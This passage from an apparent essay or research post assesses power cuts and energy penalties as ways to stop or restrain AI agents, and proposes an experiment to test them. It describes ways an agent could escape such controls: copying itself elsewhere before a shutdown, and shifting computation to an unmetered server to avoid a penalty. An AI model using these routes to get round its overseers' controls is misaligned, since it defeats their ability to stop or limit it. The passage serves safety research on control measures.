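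Cutting the supply is harder. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines whether US authorities could quickly stop an out-of-control AI by cutting its power, and calls this approach "at best a weak backstop". The authorities would first have to find the machines. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller and more numerous than training sites. The legal process would take time, and some agents might copy themselves elsewhere before it finished. The paper also cites two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power.

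Grid operators already rely on that backup power. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that the US Energy Department let a regional operator switch data centres to their own generators during a summer heat wave to free electricity for other customers. The order changed where the energy came from without requiring any computer to stop.

Some rules now under discussion would reward companies for leaving the boundary by generating their own power. Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first* describes a plan to disconnect new sites of 50 megawatts or more first during shortages, unless they supply their own power. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 59 data centres that already plan to generate power on site, with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts. Local opposition and doubts about reliability may stop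 some of them. A safety cap would therefore have to cover private generators and their fuel as well as the grid.

Caps on whole sites are also too coarse to limit how long one agent deliberates. A 50-megawatt data centre uses 100 kilowatt-hours in about seven seconds. The two-GPU server that Luo and colleagues tested draws less than a thirty-thousandth of that power and could generate text for almost three days on the same energy. An operator who wants a milder agent has to set the cap at the server, where the agent's use can be separated from everyone else's. Site-wide electricity controls are better suited to slowing or stopping an entire facility.

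### What would settle the question

Researchers could test an energy penalty by giving agents ways to avoid it. They would train several copies of a model with different penalties on the energy used by one metered server. Each copy could call a model on a second, unmetered server, switch to a more efficient model, or run more slowly. They would record the operations on every machine and how extreme the chosen plans were.

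Metered energy should fall as the charge rises, whether or not the agents think less, so the important result is the total number of operations. If that falls too, the charge limits deliberation. If it doesn't, the agents have only moved their thinking or made it more efficient. The researchers could then install more efficient processors without changing the charge, and repeat the experiment with a charge per operation.

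An energy penalty would probably work on a sealed server with fixed hardware and software, and probably fail for a capable agent with internet access and money to spend. It is harder to judge an agent that could delegate computation to an unmetered server but hasn't thought of it. The agent might behave well only because it missed the opportunity, so the researchers should tell some of the agents about the unmetered server at the start.
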